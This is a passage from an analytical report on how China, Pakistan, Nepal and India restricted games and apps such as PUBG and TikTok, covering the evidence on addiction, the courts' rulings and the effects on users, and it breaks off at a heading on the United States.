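Wang then checked the result on grades against a mock college entrance exam that 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou took in January 2022. The limit applied all autumn to students who were still 17, but stopped applying to those who turned 18 during the term. If gaming seriously harms schoolwork, students should score lower the more weeks they spent without the limit. Wang found no robust effect, only a modest decline after the eighteenth birthday in some groups, such as students in areas with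 high Internet coverage.

In *Restricting Video Games in China*, published in the Journal of Development Economics, Wang (2026) reports substantial but incomplete compliance, no clear gain in physical health, and suggestive signs of lower mental well-being. The mental well-being result needs caution. In the working version, no effect on study, grades or health remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, and both survey rounds took place during the pandemic. The students were 16 to 19, so the study cannot show whether the limits benefit younger children.

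Changes in teenagers' Internet use can also follow the school calendar. *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy on problematic use* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 546 adolescents (average age 16.49) in the summer holiday, during term and in the winter holiday. Time online and problematic Internet use fell in term and partly rebounded in the winter holiday. Adolescents with more severe problems also reported more distress. The researchers see some possible benefit from the gaming limit, but they accept that holidays and growing up could explain the pattern, and they had no unrestricted group for comparison. Since the same limit applied at weekends in term and in the holidays, the rebound suggests that school accounted for much of the fall during term.

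These results can all be true. Minors make up a small part of the playing public, so a moderate fall in their play would not be visible in Unity's records, which cover all ages. It would still appear in surveys of minors, or in surveys that compare them with slightly older students. In *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, Yang and colleagues (2023) also found less play among rural adolescents after the rules took effect. Teenagers who play less do not necessarily spend the extra time on homework.

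The heaviest players may be the most likely to evade the limit. Among the 430 participants in Zhou's first study, those who evaded it had previously averaged 265 minutes of play a day, compared with 211 for the whole group. A rule can therefore lower average play while missing many of the players most likely to have gaming disorder. None of these researchers diagnosed the disorder both before and after the limit, so the number of cases it prevented or ended is unknown.

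It is also unclear what minors did instead. Wang's app-market study estimated that use of games fell while use of social media and e-books rose, but the household survey showed no shift to short videos. The app-market study relies on estimated downloads and revenue for iPhone apps and has no data on users' ages. The household survey collected answers from teenagers themselves, but fewer than a thousand took part in each round.

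In November 2022 the game publishing committee of a government-backed Chinese games industry association, working with the research firm Gamma Data, declared that minors' gaming addiction had been "basically resolved". According to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective but report shows teenagers arent studying* (2022), the evidence was that more than 75 per cent of young players now played for less than three hours a week and that only about 15 per cent of their families reported unapproved spending.

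The legal limit for online play in an ordinary week was three hours, so nearly a quarter of young players were apparently still exceeding it, unless they were counting offline games. The share within the limit had risen by less than eight points from 67.76 per cent in 2021, and in 2024 it was 75.1 per cent, no higher than two years before. Hours of play alone also do not amount to gaming disorder. The association had an interest in good news, since its declaration raised hopes of lighter regulation, as Feng reported in *Chinese industry body declares initial victory in reducing video game addiction*. The authorities kept the limits anyway. During the 2023 Lunar New Year holiday, children could play for one hour a day, according to FOX 13 News' *China has 1-hour daily limit for kids' online games*.

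### Does China keep a healthier TikTok for itself?

Short video can hold attention as well as games can, but China has regulated it less strictly. ByteDance runs Douyin in China and TikTok abroad, and critics of TikTok often claim that Chinese children get a wholesome version while children elsewhere get an addictive one.

In September 2021 ByteDance announced a youth mode for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, that limits users under 14 to 40 minutes a day, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and adds educational material such as science experiments, according to BBC's *China*. Douyin had offered some of these features since 2018, but only as an option, according to Fox Business' *TikTok maker caps screen time for youths in China*. Outside China, TikTok later set a default limit of one hour a day for users under 18. Teenagers can continue by entering a passcode, but a parent must enter one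 for children under 13, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported.

But the youth mode applied only to accounts registered with a child's real name and age, so a child using a parent's account still got the adult app. ByteDance asked parents to help their children register, according to Feng. Users aged 14 and over had no fixed limit. Douyin also had no minimum age if a guardian consented, so on paper it was in some respects less strict than its foreign counterpart, TikTok, which had a minimum age of 13.

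Video is Chinese minors' most common online activity, at 70.3 per cent, ahead of games at 65.6 per cent, according to survey figures cited by 方, 吴 and 杨 (2026) of Beijing Normal University. The difference between the two countries' children is therefore mostly in supervision, and it depends on whether the parents have set up the account.

The government has since tried to extend that supervision to the whole phone. Regulations on protecting minors online, in force since January 2024, require companies to change functions that may addict minors, provide a "minor mode" and publish a yearly account of their work against addiction, according to an official briefing republished by the Zhengzhou municipal government. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on guidelines for the construction of minor mode*, an earlier draft of the detailed rules would have allowed 40 minutes a day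 for children under 8 and two hours for those aged 16 and 17. The draft would also have required the phone to close other apps once the time ran out.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the Internet regulator, issued softer guidelines in November 2024. They set limits of one to two hours a day for most services and a curfew from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., but parents can switch the features off or exempt their children, according to *Curbing Social Media Usage Among Children Views from Asia*. Xinhua (2024) described the guidelines as state encouragement for companies to build the minors' mode. MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025) reported that phone makers including Honor, OPPO, vivo and Xiaomi had adopted it by April 2025, along with Douyin, the messaging app WeChat and other platforms. When a parent turns the mode on, the phone's apps switch over together,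 Cao (2025) explains in *New phone 'child mode' feature to boost children's online safety*.

Minor mode is the kind of less restrictive measure preferred under a proportionality test, since the apps stay available and families decide, but it may have little effect. The legal scholar 刘 (2025), in *从限制到调控*, notes continuing doubts about its results and argues that companies lack the information to identify minors reliably and to judge what each of them needs. 方 and colleagues also found problems with the mode's content, technical protection and design, and with how the responsible bodies work together.

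The mode also restricts content, which must suit the child's age and agree with "core socialist values", according to CADE's *China activates minors mode for a wholesome internet*. Users aged 12 to 16 receive selected news, entertainment and teaching material. A parent who turns the mode on to protect a child's sleep also accepts the state's limits on what the child can see.

China sets a binding weekly limit on games and leaves the time spent on most other apps largely to parents. If minors switch from games to videos, the limit moves them to a more lightly regulated product. A legislator concerned only with compulsive use would have trouble justifying the difference, except by noting that gaming disorder is a recognised condition and compulsive video use is not. Protectionism does not explain the difference, because Chinese companies dominate both markets.

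### Licences, approval freezes and the console ban

Fortune (2021) described the 2021 time limit as a new restriction on Tencent's biggest business. The direct loss was modest, since players under 16 had brought in only 2.6 per cent of Tencent's receipts from games in China in the previous quarter. Xiao thought checking minors' accounts might cost some companies more than those players were worth, in which case the companies would do better to stop serving them.

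If anything, the limits gave an advantage to foreign games outside the Chinese system. Warren Lee, technical director of the esports company Hexing Global, told the journalist Josh Ye that the limits would "100 per cent" push more young players towards unregulated foreign games and platforms.

China also requires companies to get approval from the National Press and Publication Administration before publishing an online game. The approval process includes a check that the game has an anti-addiction mechanism, as Harris Sliwoski explains, so it helps to enforce the time limits. But the regulator also reviews the content, and a foreign studio has to work through a Chinese publisher, so a studio that accepted every restriction on minors' hours could still fail to enter the market.

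The regulator also stopped issuing game licences for nine months in 2018, while the authorities tightened their control of content (People's Daily Online, 2021). It again published no new approvals after 22 July 2021, and executives expected the process to become highly selective, according to China Briefing's *What to Make of the New Regulations in China's Gaming Industry*. Approvals of Chinese games resumed in April 2022, but foreign games had to wait until December. The freezes also badly hurt Chinese studios, so they were not simply protectionist, but the longer wait for imports gave domestic games a head start.

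The console ban was an even cruder barrier. From 2000 the government restricted the production, import and sale of games consoles, citing harm to young people, and it lifted the restrictions only in the mid-2010s. The leading console makers were Japanese and American. With their consoles off the legal market, Chinese players took up PC games and later phone games, and Chinese companies grew large selling them.

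Officials have cited the protection of young people for all of these measures, but that aim explains some much better than others. The time limits apply only to minors and leave games on sale, while approval freezes and console bans also keep games from adults.

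## Pakistan's and Nepal's bans on PUBG and TikTok

China could set playing hours because it licensed every game on its market. Pakistan and Nepal lacked this control over foreign companies, but they could order local internet providers to block a product. Both first blocked PUBG, a shooting game that officials called addictive, and later TikTok, because of the videos people posted there. The PUBG bans lasted days or weeks. Pakistan blocked TikTok four times, and Nepal blocked it for nine months. In 2025, a much wider block in Nepal set off protests that brought down the government.

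Protectionism explains little about these bans. Neither country had a large game or video app of its own to protect, and Pakistan is a close ally of China, where TikTok's parent company is based. Analysts thought the main motive for Pakistan's first TikTok ban was censorship, not hostility towards China, according to Global Voices (2021).

### Nepal's eight-day ban on PUBG

In PUBG, short for PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, up to 100 players land on an island, search for weapons and fight until one player or team is left. The South Korean company Bluehole made the game, and Tencent published the phone version.

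On 10 April 2019, a Kathmandu police unit asked the district court for permission to ban PUBG. The court agreed the same day, and on 11 April the telecoms regulator ordered providers to block the game. Paudel (2019), in *After tightening screws on porn and social media, Nepal bans popular online*, reported that parents and schools had complained of aggression and neglected studies. The unit's chief, Dhiraj Pratap Singh, said that psychiatrists had confirmed that the game's violence could make people aggressive in real life. In DW's *Nepal bans popular online survival game* (2019), an official at the regulator said instead that the court had ordered the police to consult psychologists, who then recommended the ban. Neither report names the specialists or cites a study.

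Nepal's regulator told Sharma (2019) that PUBG was "addictive to children and teenagers", but also that nobody had reported any incident linked to the game in Nepal. Singh cited "shocking incidents" abroad and wanted to act "before anything unfortunate occurs". This resembles the precautionary principle, but the advice of unnamed specialists is a weak scientific basis for applying it, and aggression is not among the criteria for gaming disorder. The police also threatened to arrest anyone who kept playing, so the ban could have harmed most the young people they meant to protect.

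Five advocates and a law graduate challenged the ban in the Supreme Court, arguing that playing a game is a form of expression and that none of the constitution's grounds for restricting expression applied. On 19 April Justice Ishwar Prasad Khatiwada suspended the ban with an interim order. He reasoned that people played PUBG for entertainment and that the authorities had to prove such a ban "just, fair and reasonable", according to The Himalayan Times' *Supreme Court stays govt ban on PUBG*.

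### Pakistan changes its reason

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) suspended PUBG on 1 July 2020, citing complaints that the game was addictive, a waste of time and bad for children's physical and psychological health (PTA, 2020). It also mentioned media reports of suicides. The Lahore High Court had told the PTA to hear the complainants and decide the matter. The PTA suspended the game before the hearing, which it set for 9 July, and invited public comments until 10 July.

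Proxima Beta, the Singapore company that held the game's rights in Pakistan, challenged the suspension in the Islamabad High Court, as did a player who was about to join an international league. The PTA's lawyer told Justice Aamer Farooq that the Punjab police had asked for the ban because of suicides. Farooq asked why the PTA had not consulted mental health experts, according to court records kept by Bolo Bhi, a Pakistani digital rights group. The lawyer replied that the game contained "some anti-Islam" material. Newsweek Pakistan reported that this contradicted the PTA's public statements and that he offered no evidence for it.

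The new reason fitted the statute better. Section 37 of the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 lets the PTA block content on grounds that include the glory of Islam, national security, public order, decency and morality, but not health. An official who believed that PUBG made children ill would still have had to describe the illness as a moral or public order problem, much as the United States defended its gambling bans at the WTO on public morals grounds.

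The PTA did this in a detailed order dated 23 July that linked PUBG to "moral turpitude". According to Dawn's *Ban on PUBG to remain in interest of public order* (2020), the PTA argued that long sessions strain the eyes, cause headaches, lower productivity and make children irritable. These arguments could also apply to other games, which the order did not cover. Afan Khan, an Islamabad advocate writing in Business Recorder, noted that the PTA relied on published opinions and letters, only one of which it discussed in any detail. He found no verified example of harm in the order apart from one suicide, about which the PTA could only speculate. The PTA answered such doubts by saying it could not "sit back waiting for something to happen".

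On 24 July Farooq set aside the suspension because the PTA had never issued the reasoned order that Section 37 requires. It had produced only a press release and the minutes of a meeting, and the press release was dated the day before the meeting. He did not decide whether PUBG harms children.

The PTA kept the game blocked anyway under its new order. It lifted the block on 30 July, after the company's lawyers described its controls against "misuse of the gaming platform". *Meeting with PUBG* (Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, 2020) does not explain that phrase. A more obvious remedy for long sessions was a daily limit like China's hour and a half for minors, which Tencent was already enforcing. Pakistan could have asked for a similar limit, although it would have been easier to evade without China's identity checks.

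### Four bans on TikTok

Ten weeks after PUBG returned, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) blocked TikTok. In *PTA Blocks TikTok in Pakistan* (2020), the regulator cited "immoral/indecent content" and TikTok's failure to build an effective system for finding it. It did not mention addiction, although the health argument applies to TikTok's feed at least as well as to a shooting game. An official told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that Prime Minister Imran Khan had taken a keen interest. A month earlier, the PTA had blocked five dating apps, including Tinder and Grindr.

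| TikTok blocked | Who ordered it | Complaint | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–19 October 2020 | PTA | Immoral and indecent videos, weak moderation | TikTok's promise to moderate by local norms and law |
| 11 March–1 April 2021 | Peshawar High Court | Videos contrary to Islamic values | A TikTok contact person for Pakistan and a promise to look for illegal videos |
| 30 June–2 July 2021 | Sindh High Court (order of 28 June) | "Immorality and obscenity", including a Pride Month campaign | The PTA's undertaking to decide the complaint within days |
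| 20 July–19 November 2021 | PTA | Failure to remove "inappropriate content" | TikTok's promise to control unlawful videos and block repeat offenders |

Pakistan blocked TikTok for about five of those thirteen months. Judges pushed both for and against the bans. In Islamabad, a martial arts trainer who promoted his club on TikTok challenged the October ban, and Chief Justice Athar Minallah ordered a senior PTA official to explain in person why the court should not suspend it. In 2019, the same court had told the PTA to respect due process before blocking anything and to write rules for using Section 37, but the PTA had still not written them. The PTA restored TikTok four days after Minallah's order.

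In Peshawar and Sindh, by contrast, judges imposed bans at the request of private citizens. The Sindh judge faulted TikTok for not respecting Islam and "the culture of Pakistan", according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Sindh High Court bans video-sharing platform till July 8 over ‘immoral content’*. Dawn (2021) reported that the court withdrew its order, without any new promise from TikTok, because the PTA had agreed to rule on the complaint.

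### How a block works as leverage

A block gives a regulator bargaining power because it is easy to impose and lift but does the company serious harm. The PTA can order internet providers to stop carrying an app's traffic and reverse the order the same day. TikTok loses its audience in Pakistan, where the app had been installed an estimated 43 million times by April 2021, according to Dawn. Its Pakistani creators lose income and complain to both sides. The company then offers concessions, and the regulator restores access on conditions.

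A regulator can still threaten a company after lifting a block. In October 2020 the PTA warned that it would "permanently block" TikTok if vulgar videos continued, and it asked for "tangible timelines", according to Campaign Asia. A permanent ban would remove the company's reason to cooperate, so a ban that can be lifted is more useful for gaining cooperation. Pakistan had learned this with YouTube, ending a three-year block in 2016 after Google launched a local version that let the government demand removals, according to Global Voices' *Pakistan lifts ban on TikTok with conditions* (2020).

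In its announcements about TikTok, the PTA asked for removals, faster moderation and penalties for people who uploaded banned material. It did not ask for changes to the recommender system, a time limit or a night curfew for children, so teenagers could watch for as long as before when the app returned.

As a way to get videos removed, the blocks may have worked. Days after the last one ended, the PTA reported that TikTok had processed 99 per cent of complaints about 43,493 videos, while Facebook had removed 53 per cent of the material reported to it, according to ProPakistani (2021). For January 2021 to June 2024, the PTA's figures in Aaj English TV's *X unlikely to block content if reported by PTA, says report* put TikTok first among the large platforms:

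| Platform | Links the PTA reported | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 109,359 | 97.9% |
| Likee | 5,760 | 96.0% |
| SnackVideo | 7,241 | 94.3% |
| YouTube | 41,954 | 86.6% |
| Facebook | 94,141 | 84.9% |
| X | 69,372 | 59.7% |

These figures begin after the first ban, so they cannot show how much TikTok's compliance changed. Likee and SnackVideo, two smaller short-video apps, complied almost as often as TikTok. They may have learned from TikTok's treatment, or such apps may comply more readily than American platforms.

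Besides indecent material, these figures include links that the PTA reported as defamatory, sectarian, in contempt of court or against Pakistan's security and defence. By July 2024 the PTA had blocked 91,889 links across all platforms in the security category and 7,152 for contempt of court, according to Dawn's account of its report to the Peshawar High Court. A government that gets platforms to remove obscene videos quickly can use the same process against criticism of judges or the army. TikTok also remained under pressure after complying, as the PTA filed that report in a case in which a lawyer was asking for a permanent ban on the app.

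### From "social harmony" to 26 platforms

Nepal's government banned TikTok on 13 November 2023, saying the app disturbed social harmony. Home Minister Narayan Kaji Shrestha spoke of harmful content and its influence on young people, and the government said it had tried to settle the matter with the company. A claim about social harmony is harder to test than one about addiction, because social harmony has no diagnostic criteria and the government itself judges what disturbs it.

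TikTok had about 2.2 million users in Nepal, and people who earned money through it protested in the streets. The Supreme Court had suspended the PUBG ban within eight days, but it declined to issue an interim order against the TikTok ban. Internet traffic in Nepal grew sharply in the first week, which suggests that users had turned to VPNs or other video services. The government lifted the ban in August 2024, after TikTok agreed to help the authorities spot misuse of the app in real time and monitor cybercrime. The agreement did not address how long people spent watching.

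The government also wanted lasting control over the other platforms. A November 2023 directive required social networks to register with the communications ministry and name people in Nepal to handle complaints. Most large companies did not comply. In late August 2025 the government gave them seven days to do so, and on 4 September it ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X. TikTok had registered and stayed online.

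On 8 September young people marched in Kathmandu and other cities against the block and against corruption. Videos, many of them on TikTok, had fed their anger for weeks by showing the luxurious lives of politicians' children. Police opened fire, and at least 19 people died that day. The government lifted the block that night, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day while crowds burned the parliament building. More than 70 people died in all.

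Anger over corruption predated the block, which alone would probably not have toppled Oli. But the block cut off millions of people at once, many of whom relied on these apps to talk to relatives working abroad. Blocking one app mainly puts pressure on the company behind it, but Nepal blocked nearly all the large ones and so put pressure on its own government.

Other governments have blocked platforms for openly political reasons. Senegal cut off TikTok in August 2023 after the arrest of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko, and by October it wanted a regulatory agreement with the company before restoring access. Azerbaijan blocked TikTok, Instagram and X in October 2026 amid protests over hijab rules, according to TechRadar's *Azerbaijan blocks TikTok, Instagram, and X amid growing protests over hijab rules*. Azerbaijan's media council spoke of information attacks from abroad, according to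 Times.am's *ՇՏեղեկատվական գրոհներ արտասահմանից․ Ադրբեջանում սահմանափակում են Telegram-ն ու TikTok-ը* (2026).

### Did they have any other means?

Pakistan and Nepal can argue that they had few other ways to reach these companies. The PTA said that PUBG was not a registered entity in Pakistan and had no contract with it. A PTA official told the Peshawar High Court that the regulator had approached TikTok's Singapore headquarters "time and again" without getting the results it wanted. A fine has little effect on a company with no local assets, and TikTok appointed its contact person for Pakistan only around the time of the March 2021 block. The argument has some merit for the first two TikTok bans.

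The reply is much weaker for PUBG. Proxima Beta took part in the hearing of 9 July and went to court, so the PTA could have held the hearing before it suspended the game. The reply is also weak for the longest TikTok ban, which began in July 2021, because TikTok had a contact person by then and the PTA's count that November showed almost complete compliance. However, TikTok may have removed many of the videos during the block to end it.

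Turkey had already used a more gradual method. Its 2020 law required large platforms to appoint a local representative and punished refusal with fines, then a ban on advertising, then slower connections. YouTube, Facebook and TikTok had agreed to appoint one by early 2021, before Turkey slowed any platform's connection. Turkey also wanted content removed faster, so its law is no model for free speech, but it is evidence that a state can get platforms to appoint a local representative without blocking them completely. Pakistan and Nepal are smaller advertising markets, so the same penalties might have had less effect there.

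A state that can influence a company only by blocking it can still choose what to demand for lifting the block. Under the proportionality test, a government that cites children's health would have to explain why it asked for videos to be removed rather than for shorter sessions or protected accounts for minors, and it would need some record of the results. The PTA counted links, and neither government is known to have measured children's playing time, sleep or mood before or after any of these bans.

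## India's three measures against apps and online games

India's blocking law, like Pakistan's, does not mention health, but India has restricted apps and games by three different legal routes. In April 2019 a court in Tamil Nadu stopped downloads of TikTok to protect children. In June 2020 the central government blocked TikTok and 58 other apps on security grounds after a clash with Chinese troops. In August 2025 Parliament banned online games played for money, whoever owns them, citing addiction and financial ruin. Only the security block permanently removed a popular video feed, so it provides the best evidence of what users do when one disappears.

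### The Madras High Court's order against TikTok

In early 2019 a petitioner named S. Muthukumar asked the Madurai bench of the Madras High Court to make officials ban TikTok. The petition blamed the app for "degrading culture", pornography, paedophiles and a "medical health issue between teens". On 3 April Justices N. Kirubakaran and S. S. Sundar prohibited downloads of the app and forbade the media to broadcast videos made with it. They did so without hearing TikTok's side, according to *S Muthukumar v. TRAI & Ors.*, a summary by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in. *Madras High Court Bans Downloading of TikTok*, also by SFLC.in, notes that the judges asked the central government whether it would pass a children's privacy law like the American one.

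Apple and Google removed TikTok from their Indian stores in mid-April, after the Supreme Court refused to block the order. TikTok had 120 million users in India, Goel (2019) reported in *India Halts Downloads of TikTok Video App, Citing Harm to Children*, and people who had already installed it could keep watching. On 22 April the Supreme Court said the ban would lapse unless the High Court ruled on TikTok's request for relief by 24 April.

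The judges lifted the ban that day and gave their reasons in *S. Muthukumar v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (2019). They had issued the ban under the court's general power to give orders to officials, not under any statute about apps. Arvind Datar, a senior advocate assisting the court, argued that the Information Technology Act already provided adequate means to act against platforms that ignored complaints. ByteDance's lawyers described a moderation system with one automated stage and three human ones, and the judges noted that the company had reportedly deleted six million doubtful videos since the ban.

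The judges treated ByteDance's reply as a promise to filter obscene material and warned that they would regard a breach as contempt of court. They cited no medical evidence and did not discuss how long children watched, although ByteDance had listed a screen-time control among its safety features. The outcome resembled Pakistan's settlements with TikTok, in which the company promised to remove videos and kept its feed. But the Indian judges gave written reasons and accepted a milder remedy within three weeks.

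They also doubted that a commercial platform could rely on the constitutional guarantee of free speech, but left the question open. In October 2026, in a case about sexual abuse material, the Supreme Court found that children have a fundamental right to internet access and that blanket bans are disproportionate, according to Hindustan Times' *Children have a fundamental right to internet access, blanket bans disproportionate* (2026).

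### The block of 59 apps

Twenty Indian soldiers died in a fight with Chinese soldiers in the Galwan valley, on the disputed border, on 15 June 2020. Two weeks later the Indian government blocked 59 apps, most of them run by Chinese companies. The blocked apps included TikTok, the messaging app WeChat and UC Browser, as DW reported in *India bans TikTok and other Chinese apps* (2020).

The government acted under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which allows blocking for reasons such as sovereignty, defence, state security and public order, but not children's health. The Press Information Bureau's announcement, *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps* (2020), described the apps' activities as "prejudicial to sovereignty and integrity of India" and referred to the "emergent nature of threats". The government never published the order itself. In *Chinese apps banned as border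 tensions rise*, the law firm Linklaters identified users' privacy as the main concern, but found it hard to see how most of the apps could threaten India's defence or public order, given what they did.

According to Sil's *App Ban* (2020), the minister Ravi Shankar Prasad called the block a "digital strike" on China. *TikTok Politics*, Mishra, Yan and Schroeder's study based on interviews with policymakers, academics and industry representatives, also places the ban within the border dispute. The security case has some merit, because if the fear is that a foreign state could demand users' data, ownership matters, and a restriction based on origin at least addresses it. Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024) traces such worries to long before 2020, but notes that the bans came with support for Indian companies. The government held a contest for developers of Indian apps, according to GNET (2020),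 a research network on extremism and technology.

This block was much harder to evade than the court's download ban. Gosain reports that installed copies of TikTok stopped working and displayed a misleading message about a network error, and that India had banned 220 apps by November 2020. One of the later bans covered the phone version of PUBG. In July 2021 the game's South Korean owner, Krafton, brought it back to India under another name and without Tencent, but players who found the original hard to put down would have noticed little difference. India blocked the new version in 2022 and readmitted it the following year.

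India's block on TikTok remains in force. The government made it permanent in January 2021, according to Particle.news' *India Rules Out Lifting TikTok Ban, IT Minister Says*. When the website opened briefly on some networks in August 2025, TikTok said that it had not restored access (Storyboard18, *TikTok ban in India still stands, company clarifies after brief website access*). The following month the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was "absolutely no proposal" to lift the ban (Storyboard18, *Centre rules out re-entry of TikTok*, 2025).

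### The Online Gaming Act of 2025

The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act applies to Indian and foreign games alike. Section 5 bans all online games played for money, whether skill or chance decides the result. Indian courts had long treated games of skill such as rummy differently from gambling, and companies had built large businesses on that distinction. The Act also provides for promoting e-sports and stake-free social games. A company that offers a money game risks a fine of up to 10 million rupees, and the people responsible risk up to three years in prison, but players commit no offence.

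Both houses passed the Bill within two days. In its preamble (India Code, 2025), Parliament named "compulsive behaviour leading to financial ruin", celebrity advertising aimed at the young, fraud, money laundering and terrorist financing. *What India's new regulations mean for online gaming*, by the gaming lawyers' association IMGL, adds addictive design, manipulative features and bots to these reasons. The version of the Bill in The Gazette of India's *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* (2025) includes "public health" alongside "public morality" and "financial sovereignty".

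The health claim is better supported than any claim about video feeds, but the government used the wrong diagnosis to support it. Its background paper, *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Bill, 2025* (2025), cites the World Health Organization's recognition of gaming disorder. That diagnosis does not require playing for money, so it applies equally to the free games that the Act promotes. Gambling disorder, which the WHO's manual also recognises, fits the banned games much better.

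The government's figures are less convincing. It told the Supreme Court that money games had harmed an estimated 450 million people, who had lost more than 20 billion rupees, according to MediaNews4U (2025). That is about 44 rupees each, or half a US dollar. When Parliament passed the Bill, officials had cited losses of 200 billion rupees a year, which is still only 444 rupees a person. Losses of that size cannot have ruined almost a third of all Indians. Presumably a much smaller group lost a great deal, and limits on deposits or losses might have protected them without closing the industry.

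In 2023 India issued rules, milder than a ban, that would have let industry bodies certify acceptable money games, but the government never put the system into operation, according to IMGL. At the state level, Nagaland, Sikkim and Meghalaya licensed online games of skill, and Tamil Nadu barred real-money play between midnight and 5 a.m. from early 2025. The central government could have studied whether these state rules reduced losses before it replaced them with a ban.

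Protectionism is an implausible motive here because the Act destroyed an Indian industry. Gameskraft, Head Digital Works, Games24x7 and MPL were among the operators that had fought earlier state bans, according to A2Z Taxcorp's *Supreme Court Banning the Online Money Gaming is within the States Power* (2026). Dream11, the country's best-known fantasy sports app, stopped its paid contests and gave up sponsoring the national cricket team. MyGov's *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Bill 2025* (2025), a government blog post published the day the Bill passed, included a projection that online gaming as a whole would double to 660 billion rupees by 2028.

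### The court challenges

Gaming companies challenged the Act in three High Courts, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court transferred the cases to itself. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*, the companies argue that a blanket ban on games of skill violates the constitutional guarantees of equality and freedom of trade, and that betting and gambling are for the states to legislate on. By December 2025 the Court had assigned the challenges to three judges, according to an order of the Supreme Court of India (2025). The challenges were still pending when the Act came into force on 1 May 2026.

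Later that month the Supreme Court upheld state bans in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, which High Courts had struck down in whole or in part. It held that the constitutional freedom of trade does not protect betting on games of skill. It also held that the states' power over "public order" covers social and economic disturbances as well as riots (Shrivastava (2026), in *Why Supreme Court Held State Laws Banning Online Gaming Are Traceable To*). In October 2026 it dismissed petitions to review the ruling, led by one from Junglee Games, which is owned by the Irish-based betting group Flutter (Tupikova (2026), in *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions*).

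The ruling badly damages the companies' argument about freedom of trade, and ThePrint's *What SC order backing retrospective GST means for legal challenge* (2026) suggested that it could dramatically alter the case against the central Act. But it may help their other argument, because if a gaming ban falls under the states' power over public order, the central government has to explain why Parliament could pass one. On 5 August 2026 the Court agreed to a final hearing, and the challenges remain pending.

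The Act's effects on players are also unclear. A campaign group has given the Court a list of 2,000 apps that it says still offer betting, some disguised as social games or e-sports, according to SahilOnline's *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law* (2026). Because the ban covers Indian and foreign apps alike, users have no legal equivalent to move to, but some may turn to illegal operators, who offer no protection to players who cannot stop.

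### Where TikTok's Indian users went

TikTok had more than 200 million users in India when the government blocked it, and Indian companies rushed to attract them. The founder of Chingari, a little-known Indian video app, wrote that night that it was getting 100,000 downloads an hour. Josh, which the Indian company Verse Innovation launched in September 2020, had 18 million downloads from Google's app store by October, according to GNET.

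American platforms soon offered the same kind of feed in India. Instagram launched Reels, its endless stream of short videos, nine days after the block, and YouTube began testing Shorts in September. The Star's *India's influencers still struggle years after TikTok ban* (2024) named YouTube and Instagram as the biggest beneficiaries of the block.

The best estimate of the shift comes from a US antitrust trial over whether Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was a monopolist. Meta's expert, the economist John List, built a "synthetic India", a weighted average of other countries chosen to match India's use of Meta's apps before the ban. If use in India and synthetic India moved together before June 2020 and diverged afterwards, the ban is the likely cause.

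| Time spent, nine months after the ban | India | Synthetic India |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | up more than 60% | no change |
| Instagram | up 150% | up about 25% |

Indians were therefore spending about twice as long on Instagram as they would have without the ban (2.5 divided by 1.25). According to Meta's internal figures, the number of teenagers who used Facebook each day rose by 12 per cent, and the average teenage user spent 27 per cent more time on it.

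Meta had an interest in these results because they helped to show that it competed with TikTok, but the judge found them persuasive. A more serious problem is that the comparison with a synthetic India cannot separate the effect of losing TikTok from that of the early arrival of Reels, although the two events were closely connected. Early figures from Cellit, a less reliable source, point the same way. Daily time rose to 2.3 times its earlier level on Instagram, by a quarter on YouTube and fivefold on ShareChat, an Indian platform. *Regulating Social Media* (2025) reports that Nepali users likewise said Instagram and Facebook filled a similar niche during Nepal's TikTok ban because of Reels.

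### Why exposure to the design barely changes

The diversion ratio is the share of a product's lost usage time that moves to a particular rival. If a teenager who watched TikTok for 70 minutes a day now spends 50 of those minutes on Reels and Shorts, the ban has reduced their exposure to endless ranked feeds by only 20 minutes. If Reels and Shorts also attract viewers who never used TikTok, the country's total exposure may grow.

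List's comparison cannot give the real ratio for India, because it reports percentage changes on Meta's apps, not the minutes TikTok lost. For the same trial, he ran an experiment in the United States that paid people $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut about two-thirds of their time on these apps. Those who gave up Instagram time moved it to TikTok and YouTube at more than twice the rate expected from their earlier habits. A national ban could shift even more time to rivals, since friends and favourite performers have to move as well.

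A study of nearly 7,000 Americans who took up TikTok, *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep*, offers some support for restricting short video. Heavy users' total screen time rose by an average of 221 minutes a week, although they spent less time on games and other social media. Short video seems to add to screen time as well as replacing other apps. A ban on the format might therefore have reduced Indians' screen time, but India banned one supplier, and rivals whose feeds also rank videos by predicted engagement took over its audience. In its Economic Survey for 2025–26, the government was still calling for a national strategy against digital addiction, according to NCAER's *What are Indians watching?*.

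The block was meant to move users from a Chinese company to an American or Indian one, so their switch does not make it a failure as a security measure. But a government that defended the same block on health grounds would have to explain why Josh and Reels stayed online.

Meta and Google gained most, and they probably also benefited from higher advertising prices. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, advertising on Facebook and Instagram became more expensive, and small businesses, which found it harder to switch, lost out, according to a study described in ProMarket. If the same happened in India, shopkeepers there paid part of the cost of a measure against China.

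The ban hurt creators more directly. The technology analyst Prasanto K. Roy said in The Financial Gazette's *The ghosts of India's TikTok* that TikTok's recommender system had found audiences for very rural people who would never have dreamed of a following. Sahil Kumar, a choreographer from Rohtak who performed folk dances, had more than 1.5 million followers on TikTok. Four years after the ban, he had 94,000 on Instagram, according to South China Morning Post's *India's influencers still struggle 4 years after TikTok ban*.

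## The United States and TikTok, from Montana's ban to the 2026 sale

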